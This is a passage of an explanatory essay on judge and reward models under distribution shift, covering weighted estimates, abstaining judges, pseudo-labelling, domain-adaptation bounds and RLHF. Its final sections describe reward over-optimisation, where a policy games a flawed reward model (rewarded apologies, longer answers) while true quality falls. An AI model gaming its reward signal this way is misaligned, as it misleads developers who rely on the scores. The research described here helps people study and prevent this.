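
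Double robustness does not help with concept shift, because the approval model and the residuals both reflect the rule the raters used. Similarly, in Song and colleagues' housing data, every method they compared, including the ordinary analysis of labelled items alone, was biased when an item's chance of having a label depended on the missing value itself.

### What happens as overlap fades

Weighted estimates become less precise as some kinds of answers become rare in the labelled sample. In the next table, the total stays at 500 labelled answers while the number of hard ones falls. Hard answers make up 20% of the pool throughout.

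| Hard answers labelled | Weight of each | Standard error of weighted PPI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.015 | ± 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.015 | ± 0.03 |
| 25 | 4 | 0.025 | ± 0.05 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.052 | ± 0.10 |

The intervals in the table use the true variances. A developer has to estimate these from the sample, which is unreliable with only five hard answers. The judge model is right about 65% of hard answers, so there is a 12% chance that it is right about all five. All five residuals are then zero, and the sample contains no evidence that the judge model errs on hard answers. The usual formula gives its narrowest intervals in samples like this, even though their estimates are among the most misleading. The estimate would be about 0.85 with an interval of ± 0.02, which excludes the true value of 0.82.

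This always happens when the sample contains no hard answers. The everyday answers get all the weight, and the developer applies their mean residual of 0.025 to the whole pool, which gives an estimate of about 0.855 with an interval from 0.83 to 0.88. That interval is much too narrow. Everyday answers contribute 0.72 to the approval rate and hard ones could contribute between 0 and 0.20, so the true rate could be between 0.72 and 0.92 even before sampling error.

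Zou and colleagues rule this out by assuming a fixed minimum chance of a label. Testa and colleagues relax that assumption (see the first section), but the sample still has to contain enough answers of each kind. Before trusting an interval, the developer should count the labels in each important group and check the largest weights. If a group has few labels, it is safer to collect more or to report the approval rate without that group.

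### Letting the judge model abstain

A developer can also restrict the judge model to cases where it is likely to agree with people. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents such a method for comparisons between two answers. The judge model gives a verdict only when its confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise a stronger model judges the pair, and if no model is confident enough, the pair gets no verdict.

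To choose a threshold, Jung and colleagues start with a very high one and check how often the judge model disagrees with people on the labelled pairs above it. They compute an upper confidence limit for the disagreement rate, then lower the threshold as long as that limit stays within the target. For example, suppose the target is at most 15% disagreement, and the judge model disagrees with people on 36 of the 300 pairs above some threshold. The observed rate is 12%, and the one-sided 90% limit is about 14.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If the labelled pairs come from the same distribution as the pool, the method meets its target with at least 90% probability.

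The judge model's confidence is the average of the probabilities it gives when asked for a verdict several times, each time with a different few examples of human preferences. On Chatbot Arena data, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 85% agreement, a series of three models (Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) gave verdicts on 63% of pairs and abstained on the rest. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits. When GPT-4 had to judge every pair, it agreed with people on only about 78% of them.

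Jung and colleagues also tested the method under a distribution shift. They randomly divided the models in the Arena data into two groups, chose the thresholds on pairs from one group and tested them on pairs from the other. Across 1,000 splits, the method still met each target more than 90% of the time, though it gave verdicts on slightly fewer pairs. This is encouraging for developers who want to evaluate new models with old labels, but the shift was probably mild, because the prompts and voters came from the same site and random groups of models are likely to be similar in quality and style. The test gives little indication of how the method would perform on a model unlike all the earlier ones, such as the adversarial policy in *Causal Judge Evaluation*.

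The guarantee also limits disagreement only on the pairs that get a verdict, which are the easier ones, so it does not cover the pool average. When Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements per pair, the share of raters on the majority side was 90% for pairs with a verdict and 82% for the rest. In a pool of 100,000 pairs, about 37,000 would have no verdict at the 85% target. The developer would need human labels for a random sample of these to estimate the average over the whole pool.

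Some of the judges' shortfall in Lee and colleagues' results may come from disagreement among the voters. By these agreement figures, even a judge that always sided with the majority would match a single rater only 82% to 90% of the time on such pairs. For Alpaca-13B's win rate of 36%, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity would need about 86% on both before the Rogan–Gladen adjustment beat an average of the human votes. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different Arena pairs.

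## Training on the pool with labels derived from human judgements

Five hundred labels are few for training a reward model, so the developer can also run a judge model over the pool and train on its confident verdicts as if people had given them. Researchers call these verdicts pseudo-labels, and they call learning from labelled and unlabelled items together semi-supervised learning.

PPI uses the human labels to remove the judge model's bias from an estimated average. Pseudo-labelling has no such correction, so the new model learns the judge model's mistakes along with its correct verdicts.

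### How pseudo-labelling works

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, apply the usual procedure to comparisons between two answers:

1. Train a model on the human-labelled sample.
2. Run the model over the pool and give each item its most probable label.
3. Keep the items for which that probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.8, and set the others aside.
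4. Train again on the human labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model, and stop after a fixed number of rounds.

The developer recomputes every pseudo-label in each round, so an item can enter the training set, leave it or change its label. The method of He and colleagues continues training the same model from round to round. PerSPL, Xu and colleagues' method for learning each user's preferences, restarts the model from random weights each round, which should make it easier to drop earlier mistakes.

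Training the judge model on all its own verdicts would change it little, because it already produces those verdicts. Training it only on verdicts above a confidence threshold can teach it something new. Suppose the 500 human labels show that people reject answers that ignore the question. The model then confidently rejects thousands of such answers in the pool, many of which open with the same stock phrase. After retraining, it can use the phrase to judge answers whose relevance was unclear. If the phrase goes with bad answers throughout the pool, accuracy improves. If it doesn't, the model has learned a false cue and will apply it with more confidence in the next round.

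Wrong pseudo-labels do more damage than the same number of random mistakes. If raters chose the wrong label at random on 40% of hard answers, a model trained on enough hard answers could still learn the right verdicts, because the correct label would still be more common for every kind of answer. A pseudo-label depends only on the item's features, so the judge model makes the same mistake on every similar item, and the next model learns to repeat it.

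### What confidence filtering does to the training set

In the running example, suppose the filter keeps 90% of the everyday answers, with 95% of their pseudo-labels correct, and 30% of the hard ones, with 60% correct.

| | Everyday | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the pool | 80,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Pseudo-labels kept | 72,000 | 6,000 | 78,000 |
| Wrong pseudo-labels | 3,600 | 2,400 | 6,000 |
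| Error rate | 5% | 40% | 7.7% |

The overall error rate is 7.7%, but the labels on hard answers are only slightly better than random guesses. The judge model in the first section had the same error rates on easy and hard answers across the whole pool, and its overall rate was 12%. If this is the same model, the filter hasn't selected the answers within each group that the model judges well. The overall rate fell only because the filter discarded 14,000 of the 20,000 hard answers.

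The filter also creates a covariate shift. Hard answers make up 20% of the pool but 7.7% of the kept answers, so the next model trains mostly on questions that the first model could already handle. The developer could restore the pool's proportions by weighting each hard answer by 2.6 and each everyday one by 0.87, but this would give the wrong labels more influence and raise the weighted error rate back to 12%.

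A random sample of 500 contains about 100 human labels on hard answers, and the pseudo-labels outnumber them 60 to 1. Developers can offset this by giving the human labels a fixed share of the training loss. In PerSPL, that share is between 60% and 80%, depending on the data set.

The developer has to audit the pseudo-labels in each group separately. A random check of 200 kept answers would include only about 15 hard ones, and the developer would probably report an error rate between 4% and 11%. Checking 100 hard answers would estimate the 40% error rate among them to within about ten points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may over-represent easy answers. They did not measure the pseudo-labels' accuracy or the share the filter kept in each subgroup, and they advise anyone who deploys the method to check both.

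### When unlabelled inputs can help

Even when the sample and the pool share a distribution, unlabelled items can help train a judge model only if the mix of inputs, p(x), is related to the labelling rule, p(y|x). The model has to learn p(y|x), but unlabelled items provide information only about p(x).

The most common assumption of this kind is the cluster assumption, which holds that items in the same dense group tend to have the same label. The boundary between labels should then run through regions with few items. Oliver and colleagues illustrate this with a standard toy data set of points in two interlocking crescents. A few labelled points leave the boundary ambiguous, but the unlabelled points show the crescents' shape, and a good method draws the boundary between the two crescents.

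Suppose the pool consisted of two well-separated clusters, and people would approve 95% of the answers in one and reject 95% in the other. The developer could find the clusters without any labels, then label five answers from each and take the majority verdict, which would be wrong for a given cluster only about 0.1% of the time. But clusters of answers often reflect something else, such as topic. If one cluster contains answers to everyday questions and the other contains answers to hard ones, and people approve half of the answers in the hard cluster, knowing which answers belong to that cluster doesn't help to separate the good ones from the bad.

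In *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008), Ben-David, Lu and Pál asked what the pool contributes when the developer assumes nothing about how labels relate to inputs. They proved that for some simple kinds of rule on a single numerical feature, even complete knowledge of a smooth input distribution reduces the number of labels needed by at most a constant factor, such as two. They conjectured that this holds more generally.

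Suppose, for example, that people approve every answer whose quality score is above some unknown cut-off. With labels for 500 randomly chosen answers, the developer knows that the cut-off lies between the highest-scoring rejected answer and the lowest-scoring approved one. On average, about 0.4% of the pool, or 400 answers, lies in that gap. The developer can use the pool to see how those 400 answers are spread and make a somewhat better guess, but the pool doesn't show where in the gap the cut-off is.

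The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out large gains when the cluster assumption is true. But Ben-David, Lu and Pál also warn that the assumption can mislead. Even when each label corresponds to a single-peaked group of items, the sparsest region between the groups can be a poor place for the boundary.

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) relate the value of unlabelled data to the direction of causation between features and label. If the features cause the label, they argue, the process that produces the features is normally independent of the mechanism that turns them into labels. The distribution of inputs, p(x), then carries no information about that mechanism, so unlabelled items don't help. If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, p(x) is a mixture with one component for each label, and its shape can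 reveal the groups. In published benchmark results, they found that semi-supervised methods had helped mainly where the label caused the features or the two had a common cause.

The causal direction between features and label also affects which kind of shift to assume. It is natural to assume that p(y|x) stays fixed when the features cause the label, and that p(x|y) stays fixed when the label causes the features.

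Human judgement seems to belong to the first case, since a rater reads an answer and then gives a verdict. If that were the only link between answers and verdicts, unrated answers would carry no information about people's standards. But the two may also share a cause. Whether an assistant knew the relevant facts affects both how specific its answer is and whether an informed rater approves of it, so good and bad answers may form separate groups. This would make pseudo-labelling more promising for factual accuracy than for matters of taste, but none of the experiments below tests this.

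### A bound on the error in the pool

The best-known theoretical result for a pool with a different distribution comes from *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010) by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues. For two labels and any model f in the class that the developer considers, leaving out sampling error, it states that

err_P(f) ≤ err_Q(f) + d + e*.

- err_P(f) and err_Q(f) are the model's error rates in the pool and in the human-labelled sample's distribution.
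- d is the divergence term. For any two models in the class, the developer can compare how often they disagree in the pool with how often they disagree in the sample. The largest such difference is d.
- e* is the smallest value of err_Q(g) + err_P(g) for any single model g in the class.

To prove the bound, let f* be the model with the smallest combined error. Whenever f is wrong about an item in the pool, either f* is wrong too or f and f* disagree, so err_P(f) is at most err_P(f*) plus their disagreement rate in the pool. That rate is at most d higher than their disagreement rate in the sample. In the sample, f and f* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most err_Q(f) + err_Q(f*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

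The developer can estimate the first term from the human labels. The second needs only features, because it depends on whether two models disagree, not on which is right. In the running example, the labelled sample has 250 everyday and 250 hard answers. If models see only the type of question, two that differ only on hard questions disagree on half of the sample and a fifth of the pool, so d = 0.3. A classifier that distinguishes the sample from the pool gives the same information, since its best accuracy of 65% in the earlier test equals (1 + 0.3)/2.

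The third term includes the error of f* in the pool, which the developer cannot compute without pool labels. Suppose raters label a random sample of the pool, so d = 0, and the model reproduces their verdicts exactly, so err_Q(f) = 0. Suppose also that the raters used the old guideline, and that 10% of the pool consists of medical answers that they would approve but that are unacceptable under the new guideline. Every model must be wrong about these answers in one of the two sets, so e* = 0.10. The model's true error rate in the pool is also 10%, even though both terms the developer can measure are zero.

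Pseudo-labels cannot replace the missing human labels for the pool. If the developer used the judge model's verdicts as labels, the judge model would appear to make no errors there, and e* would look small regardless of how people would have labelled the pool.

The bound can also be too loose to use. For a model that approves everything, the error rate in the even-split sample is 0.30. No model based on question type does better on both sets, so e* = 0.30 + 0.18 = 0.48, and the bound is 0.30 + 0.3 + 0.48 = 1.08. An error rate cannot exceed 1, and this model's error rate in the pool is 0.18. The bound is more useful for explaining why a method failed than for predicting how well it will do.

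It also warns against trying to fix the mismatch by discarding every feature that distinguishes the two sets. Suppose people approved 90% of answers to everyday questions but only 10% of answers to hard ones. A single model that uses the question type can be wrong on 10% of each set, so e* = 0.20. Removing the question type lowers d from 0.3 to 0, but the best remaining model approves everything and is wrong on 50% of the sample and 26% of the pool, so e* rises to 0.76.

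### Unlabelled images from classes that nobody labelled

In 2018, Oliver and colleagues ran an early systematic test of what happens when the pool doesn't match the sample. They first compared several methods on matched data, using 4,000 labelled and 41,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10. A network trained on the labels alone misclassified 20.3% of test images. Pseudo-labelling reduced this to 17.8%. The best method reduced it to 13.1% by penalising the network for low-confidence predictions and for predictions that changed when the image changed slightly.

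Oliver and colleagues then trained the network to recognise only the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels for each. The unlabelled images always came from four classes, but the number of animal classes among them varied from four to none. When there were none, all the unlabelled images showed vehicles. The methods performed worse as the overlap shrank, and adding mismatched images could produce a higher error rate than using no unlabelled images. They didn't retune the methods for each mixture, and they say that doing so might have narrowed the gap.

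Han, Ye and Zhan (2023), in *On Pseudo-Labeling for Class-Mismatch Semi-Supervised Learning*, found the same decline and explained how it arises. They used the six animal classes again, with 20,000 unlabelled images. The first round of pseudo-labels was spread fairly evenly across the classes for images of the six animals, but was lopsided for images of vehicles, because vehicles resemble some animals more than others in the features the network uses. The imbalance grew in later rounds because there were no human labels on the vehicles to correct the wrong pseudo-labels. When all the unlabelled images were vehicles, the final network assigned almost all of them to a single animal class, along with many images of the other five animals.

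Han and colleagues then asked which label would be best for such images. They assumed the developer already knew which images came from outside the labelled classes, and compared four ways of treating these images on five image collections. The table shows accuracy on the labelled classes for three of those collections.

| Treatment of images from other classes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
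|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 76.2% | 58.7% | 48.1% |
| Give each outside class the label of a known class | 76.0% | 50.5% | 45.6% |
| Put them all in one extra class | 78.0% | 58.8% | 49.6% |
| Give them their true classes | 79.3% | 63.9% | 56.0% |

Forcing the images into the known classes lowered accuracy, even though Han and colleagues tried ten random pairings of the classes and reported the best. Labelling them as something else usually helped, and labelling them with their true classes helped most. A classifier that learns to tell planes from trucks may learn to look for wings, which also help it tell birds from dogs. These results support Huang and colleagues' view that pictures of wolves can help a classifier tell dogs from cats.

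Since real pools don't come with this knowledge, Han and colleagues propose a method that approximates it. For confident predictions, it keeps the same number of pseudo-labels in every known class so that no class dominates. It groups the low-confidence images into clusters and treats each cluster as an extra class. They report that this improved on training with labels alone at every level of mismatch.

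The 5,000 refusals that the labelled sample missed in an earlier example could cause the same problem among assistant answers. Refusals resemble one another, so the judge model might approve nearly all of them, and the next round of training would then use thousands of identical labels that no person had given.

### Pseudo-labels for preference data

Every pair of answers in preference data has a valid label, since either one answer is better or the two are tied, but pseudo-labels can still be unreliable for some kinds of pairs. He and colleagues took about 700,000 comparisons from eight public data sets and hid most of the labels. They trained the language models Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B on the remaining labels, then ran three rounds of pseudo-labelling. A third model, PairRM, was already a reward model, so they gave it only unlabelled comparisons, from another data set. The scores below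 are percentages of correct choices on RewardBench, a test for reward models where guessing scores about 50%.

| Model | Labelled comparisons | Average before | Average after | "Chat Hard" before | "Chat Hard" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 175,000 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 36.0 | 35.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43,750 | 68.8 | 84.2 | 40.8 | 59.2 |
| PairRM | None added | 58.0 | 70.1 | 53.3 | 43.0 |

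The averages rose for all three models. With every label available, Gemma reached 65.8 and Llama 86.2, so the pseudo-labels gave most of the benefit of the missing labels. But scores on "Chat Hard", a category of trickier conversations, improved only for Llama. He et al. attribute this to answer length. The ordinary chat category tends to reward longer answers and "Chat Hard" simpler ones, and they suggest that small models cannot learn both patterns.

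Pseudo-labelling doesn't explain Gemma's low score in that category, because Gemma scored only 37.5 there even with all the true labels. PairRM is a clearer warning. After training only on its own confident predictions, it lost ten points on "Chat Hard" while its average rose by twelve, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed the loss.

A model that scores higher on a benchmark of comparisons doesn't necessarily produce labels good enough to train an assistant. Tao and Li (2025) tested this in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*. They took 100,000 comparisons from a public data set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the human labels on half of them to train OPT-125M, a very small language model. This model then labelled the other half. Tao and Li trained one copy of the larger OPT-1.3B on these labels and another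 on the original human labels for the same comparisons.

The small model agreed with the human labels only 60.6% of the time, but a large reward model gave the copy trained on its labels an average score of 4.84, compared with 4.63 for the copy trained on human labels. The results were similar for larger students and for a data set of summaries. When Tao and Li gave the small model human labels for only a sixteenth of the data, the scores were 4.31 and 4.37. GPT-4, which they also used as a judge, preferred each copy about equally often, but a test with 100 prompts for each pair of models could miss a difference of about ten percentage points.

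They attribute the result to the quality of the human labels. Where the small model and the raters disagreed, the large reward model scored the small model's choice higher in 44.3% of cases. GPT-4's judgements of these pairs also varied more when it was asked repeatedly, so the two answers were probably close in quality. That explains why many disagreements did little harm, but the reward model still scored the raters' choice higher in the other 55.7%.

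Another of Tao and Li's experiments suggests that the scores aren't very sensitive to the labels. An untrained copy of OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2. A copy trained only on the comparisons where the small model's choices differed from the raters', with the small model's choices as labels, still scored 4.01. Every trained copy first learned to imitate the answers that its labels marked as better. This step probably accounts for much of the improvement, because both answers in a pair are usually sensible replies. The result shows that a small model's labels can be good enough for this kind of training, but it is weaker evidence that they are as good as people's. Models also did all the scoring, so the experiment doesn't establish which assistant people would prefer.

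Because Tao and Li split a single data set in two, the labelled and unlabelled comparisons had the same distribution. The small model labelled the kind of comparison that people had already judged, which is easier than supervising tasks beyond its ability.

### When the unlabelled answers come from another source

Developers often have many single answers to prompts but few comparisons between answers. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee and colleagues used one score threshold to assign pseudo-labels to single answers from a different data set than the comparisons. They trained on 611 labelled comparisons from UltraFeedback and 20,786 unlabelled answers from UltraChat. The model learned only from the comparisons at first. Their weight then fell during training to their share of the data, about 3%, so the pseudo-labels had most of the weight by the end.

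With Mistral 7B, the method achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 26.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 18.2% for the best alternative. It also beat alternatives that had ten times as many labelled comparisons. The results for Llama 3 were less impressive. With 611 labelled comparisons, the method scored 14.8% and the procedure of He and colleagues scored 14.9%. With ten times as many, the method led by 20.7% to 16.7%.

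These figures are weak evidence about human judgement, because GPT-4 supplied the preferences in UltraFeedback and GPT-4 Turbo judged the benchmark. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from inferring preferences. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the trained model lists materials and numbered steps for sewing on a button, as a similar answer in UltraChat does. Imitating well-written answers could have produced the same improvement.

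A toy experiment in the same paper raises a similar doubt. The preferred "answer" was always the shortest word in a prompt, and the model had ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unlabelled words. Lee and colleagues reversed half of the labels, so that the labels no longer indicated which word was better. The method still chose correctly 75.7% of the time, so its success can hardly have come from the labels.

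Lee and colleagues used a pool from another source but did not vary how much it differed from the labelled data. Xu and colleagues varied this difference in a controlled experiment with simulated users. Each user was a random mixture of ten reward models and preferred the answer the mixture scored higher. The researchers then reversed 20% of the labels to make the task harder. Six language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, wrote the answers in the labelled comparisons. The unlabelled answers came partly from the same six models and partly from two others, Command R+ and GPT-4 Turbo.

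The next table shows how much the unlabelled answers improved accuracy, in percentage points, over the same model trained on labels alone. "Existing users" took part in the main training, while "new users" supplied a few comparisons afterwards.

| Unlabelled answers from the two other models | All users (95% interval) | Existing users | New users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.21 (2.58 to 3.82) | 4.25 | 2.17 |
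| 25% | 3.07 (2.31 to 3.73) | 4.13 | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.14 (1.32 to 2.90) | 3.24 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.22 (0.57 to 1.84) | 2.27 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.66 (0.10 to 1.18) | 1.54 | −0.21 |

The gain fell by about four-fifths as the source of the answers moved fully outside the labelled set, and it disappeared for new users. Xu and colleagues emphasise that the overall gain stayed above zero, but half a point may not be worth the cost to a developer of generating and processing the extra answers.

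The decline was gentler than in the experiments with missing classes, probably because the shift was milder. A simulated user applies the same scoring rule to every answer, whichever model wrote it, so the experiment changes the mix of inputs but not the rule. In the bound, this increases d and leaves e* largely unchanged. Real people might judge an unfamiliar style by different standards, or notice things that the recorded features omit. The two other models were also assistants of the same generation as the six. Xu and colleagues state that the experiment doesn't establish robustness to changes in topic, in users or over time, or to deliberately misleading answers.

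This experiment used the same test comparisons for every pool, so it measured whether outside answers help a model judge familiar ones, as Oliver and colleagues did with animals and vehicles. A developer who wants correct labels on the outside answers needs to test the model against human judgements of those answers.

Two of PerSPL's four main data sets also came from real users, though with no deliberate shift. For people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, adding unlabelled summaries raised accuracy by 1.3 to 1.8 points for existing users and by 0 to 0.6 points for new ones. These gains depended on centring the scores of each labelled pair, without which the same unlabelled summaries lowered accuracy for existing users by about six points. The confidence threshold mattered much less. On another data set, a threshold of 0.5, which keeps almost everything, lowered accuracy by only 0.19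 points compared with the setting Xu and colleagues chose.

### Checking whether the pseudo-labels helped

Pseudo-labels can look much better than they are if the new model is compared with a weak baseline trained on the human labels alone. Oliver and colleagues cite an earlier study in which unlabelled images cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 34.9% to 12.4%. When they gave the same method and its baseline 1,000 tuning runs each, the error rate fell only from 20.3% to 16.4%. A network trained first on a different labelled dataset and then on the 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had an error rate of 12.1% without using any unlabelled images, lower than every semi-supervised method they tried on that network. Judge models for text already start from a language model trained on a great deal of other data, so the pool may add less.

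The check also needs human labels that neither model has trained on. Using a formula that assumes nothing about the true error rate, Oliver and colleagues calculate that estimating the rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 of these labels. With 500 labels, the same formula gives a margin of about six points, which is larger than most of the gains above.

Comparing the two models on the same answers is more efficient, because only the answers on which exactly one model is right affect the result. Suppose there are 40 such answers among the 500 with test labels, and the new model is right on 28 of them. The improvement is 3.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3, which is reasonable evidence of a real gain. But this leaves none of the 500 labels for training, and the test would also provide little evidence about hard answers.

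## When training changes the answers being judged

In the experiments so far, the pool stayed the same while the judge model learned, but in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) it changes. People compare answers from one version of a model, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and training then changes the model, or policy, so that its answers score higher. The reward model learned from the old policy's answers but has to score the new policy's, so even a random sample of comparisons stops being representative once training begins.

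*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model must be reliable on the kinds of output that training will steer the language model towards, as well as predict existing comparisons well.

### How a small error becomes a large one

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose this happens in the running example. Of the 100,000 answers, 2% contain a needless apology. People approve 30% of those and 83% of the rest, or 82% overall. The reward model's score is its predicted chance of approval. It predicts 90% for the apologetic answers and is right about the rest.

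This error is hard to detect at first. Only about ten of the 500 labelled answers contain an apology. The error raises the average score by 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, which is less than the standard error of 500 random labels. Training then rewards apologies until they appear in 60% of answers.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with an apology | 2% | 60% |
| Average score from the reward model | 0.83 | 0.87 |
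| Share that people approve | 0.82 | 0.51 |

Researchers call this reward over-optimisation: the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for falls.

People's standards haven't changed, so this is covariate shift, with the answer as part of the input. The developer could in principle reweight the old labels, giving each apologetic answer a weight of 0.6/0.02 = 30 and each other answer 0.4/0.98 = 0.41. But the mean squared weight is 18.2, which reduces the effective sample size from 500 to about 28.

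A change of prompts can also cause a mismatch, but it needs a different remedy. The probability of a prompt–answer pair is p(prompt) × π(answer | prompt), where π is the policy. New users or a new product change p(prompt), while training changes π(answer | prompt). A developer can collect the new prompts and have people judge answers to them before training starts, but the new answers don't exist until training has produced them. Comparing only the prompts in the two sets won't reveal this change in the answers.

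### The first measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of paying people to label answers at every step. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against a small model's scores and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved.

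They optimised by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n selection, in which the policy generates n answers and the small model selects the one it scores highest. They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the log of how many times more probable each answer is under the new policy than under the old, averaged over the new policy's answers. For the apologies, it is 0.6 × ln 30 + 0.4 × ln 0.41 ≈ 1.7. For best-of-n, it is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

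With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score for best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd).

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, it peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and reaches zero at d = 5. Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a gain of 0.99, and choosing from about 1,400 reaches the peak. With 60,000 answers, the gain falls to 1.16. Selection would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, but reinforcement learning can move a policy much further. The gold scores for reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), with its own coefficients.

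Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers leaving the distribution on which the reward model was trained. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, but at some length they stop being better, and the training data contains no comparisons that show this. Random noise in the reward model cannot explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores partly selects answers whose noise happens to be high, and the real gain is the predicted gain multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, the real gain is half the predicted gain, but more selection still improves quality.

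The gold model was a reward model similar in design to the ones it was used to test, and the setup leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they want. The curves therefore show how the problem develops but not how large it would be with human raters.

### What later work found

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that quality, measured by GPT-4's preferences, also rises and then falls under these methods. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the decline can begin before training has gone through the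 data once, so repeated passes over the same comparisons cannot be the only cause.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the number of comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no information about any others. A policy can therefore do no better on average than to pick the best of the answers that people compared and that suit the prompt. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most s√(2 ln N), so the gain grows extremely slowly with the data. A separate argument limits it to s√(2K), where K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Together, up to constants, the gain is proportional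 to

√(min{ln M, K}).

A developer should let K grow with ln M. If every answer suited every prompt, their upper bound would limit the useful KL divergence to about 7 for 500 comparisons and 14 for 500,000. This thousandfold increase in data would double the limit and raise the maximum gain by about 40%.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to compare answers from one policy, then trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons. With the smallest reward model and noiseless labels, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak score, but ln M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels ln M fitted slightly better. The square root had a clearer advantage with the larger reward models when the labels had no noise. These results support the slow growth of the peak score well, but they give less support to the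 square root. The experiments did not test human preferences or actual policy training.

### A bound with three sources of error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between a policy's measured objective and its true one. The measured objective is the reward model's average score minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. The true one uses people's preferences and the exact penalty. Three errors add up:

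- **Sampling error** arises because the developer evaluates the policy on a limited number of prompts and answers.
- **Reward-shift error** arises because the reward model is less accurate on the new policy's answers.
- **KL clipping error** arises because developers cap extreme log-ratios when they compute the penalty, which makes training more stable but leaves part of the movement unpenalised.

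The reward-shift term is C × √L. L is the reward model's mean squared error on the kind of data it was trained on, and C is the square root of the mean squared importance weight for prompt–answer pairs. If e is the reward model's error and w the weight, the derivation takes one line:

|E_P[e]| = |E_Q[w e]| ≤ √E_Q[w²] × √E_Q[e²] = C × √L.

In the apology example, L = 0.02 × 0.6² = 0.0072 and C = √18.2 = 4.26, so the term is 0.36, the same as the actual error after training. The bound is this tight because the reward model errs only on the answers that training made more common.

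The next table gives all three terms at 95% confidence, with eight answers per prompt, a penalty weight of 0.016 and log-ratios capped at 2.

| Source of error | 1,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.07 | 0.007 |
| Reward shift | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| KL clipping | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A larger evaluation with the same reward model would therefore give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Reducing the reward-shift term requires a more accurate reward model or comparisons of answers closer to the current policy's.

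Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for answers. The pool is 80% everyday questions, so if people had judged equal numbers of everyday and hard ones, the prompt factor would be √1.36 = 1.17 and the reward-shift limit would rise to 0.42. A developer who can estimate both factors can see which mismatch matters more.

Often they can't. L depends on people's true preferences on an absolute scale, which comparisons don't reveal. C is finite only if the old policy had some chance of producing every answer the new one gives, which is the overlap condition again. Even then C can be very large, because small changes multiply over a long answer. If each word independently contributed a mean squared weight of 1.02, a 500-word answer would have C ≈ 141. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the bound would be uninformative unless the reward model's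 root-mean-square error was below 0.007. Tang and colleagues prove the bound but do not test it in a training run.

### Unfamiliar prompts and larger reward models

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a training report from NVIDIA, shows both kinds of shift. The team trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters for reasoning and general assistance, and found that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, because its scores became misleading. They therefore used only prompts from the reward model's training data, and left out mathematics and competitive programming, where automatic checks are more reliable. In early runs that included mathematics prompts, the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell by 2%.

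This takes care of the prompts, but the answers can still drift. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of different sizes to see how much the reward model's size matters. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, scores rose largely because answers got longer. With the 72-billion-parameter one, answer length was much more stable, and the AIME score ended about 3% higher.

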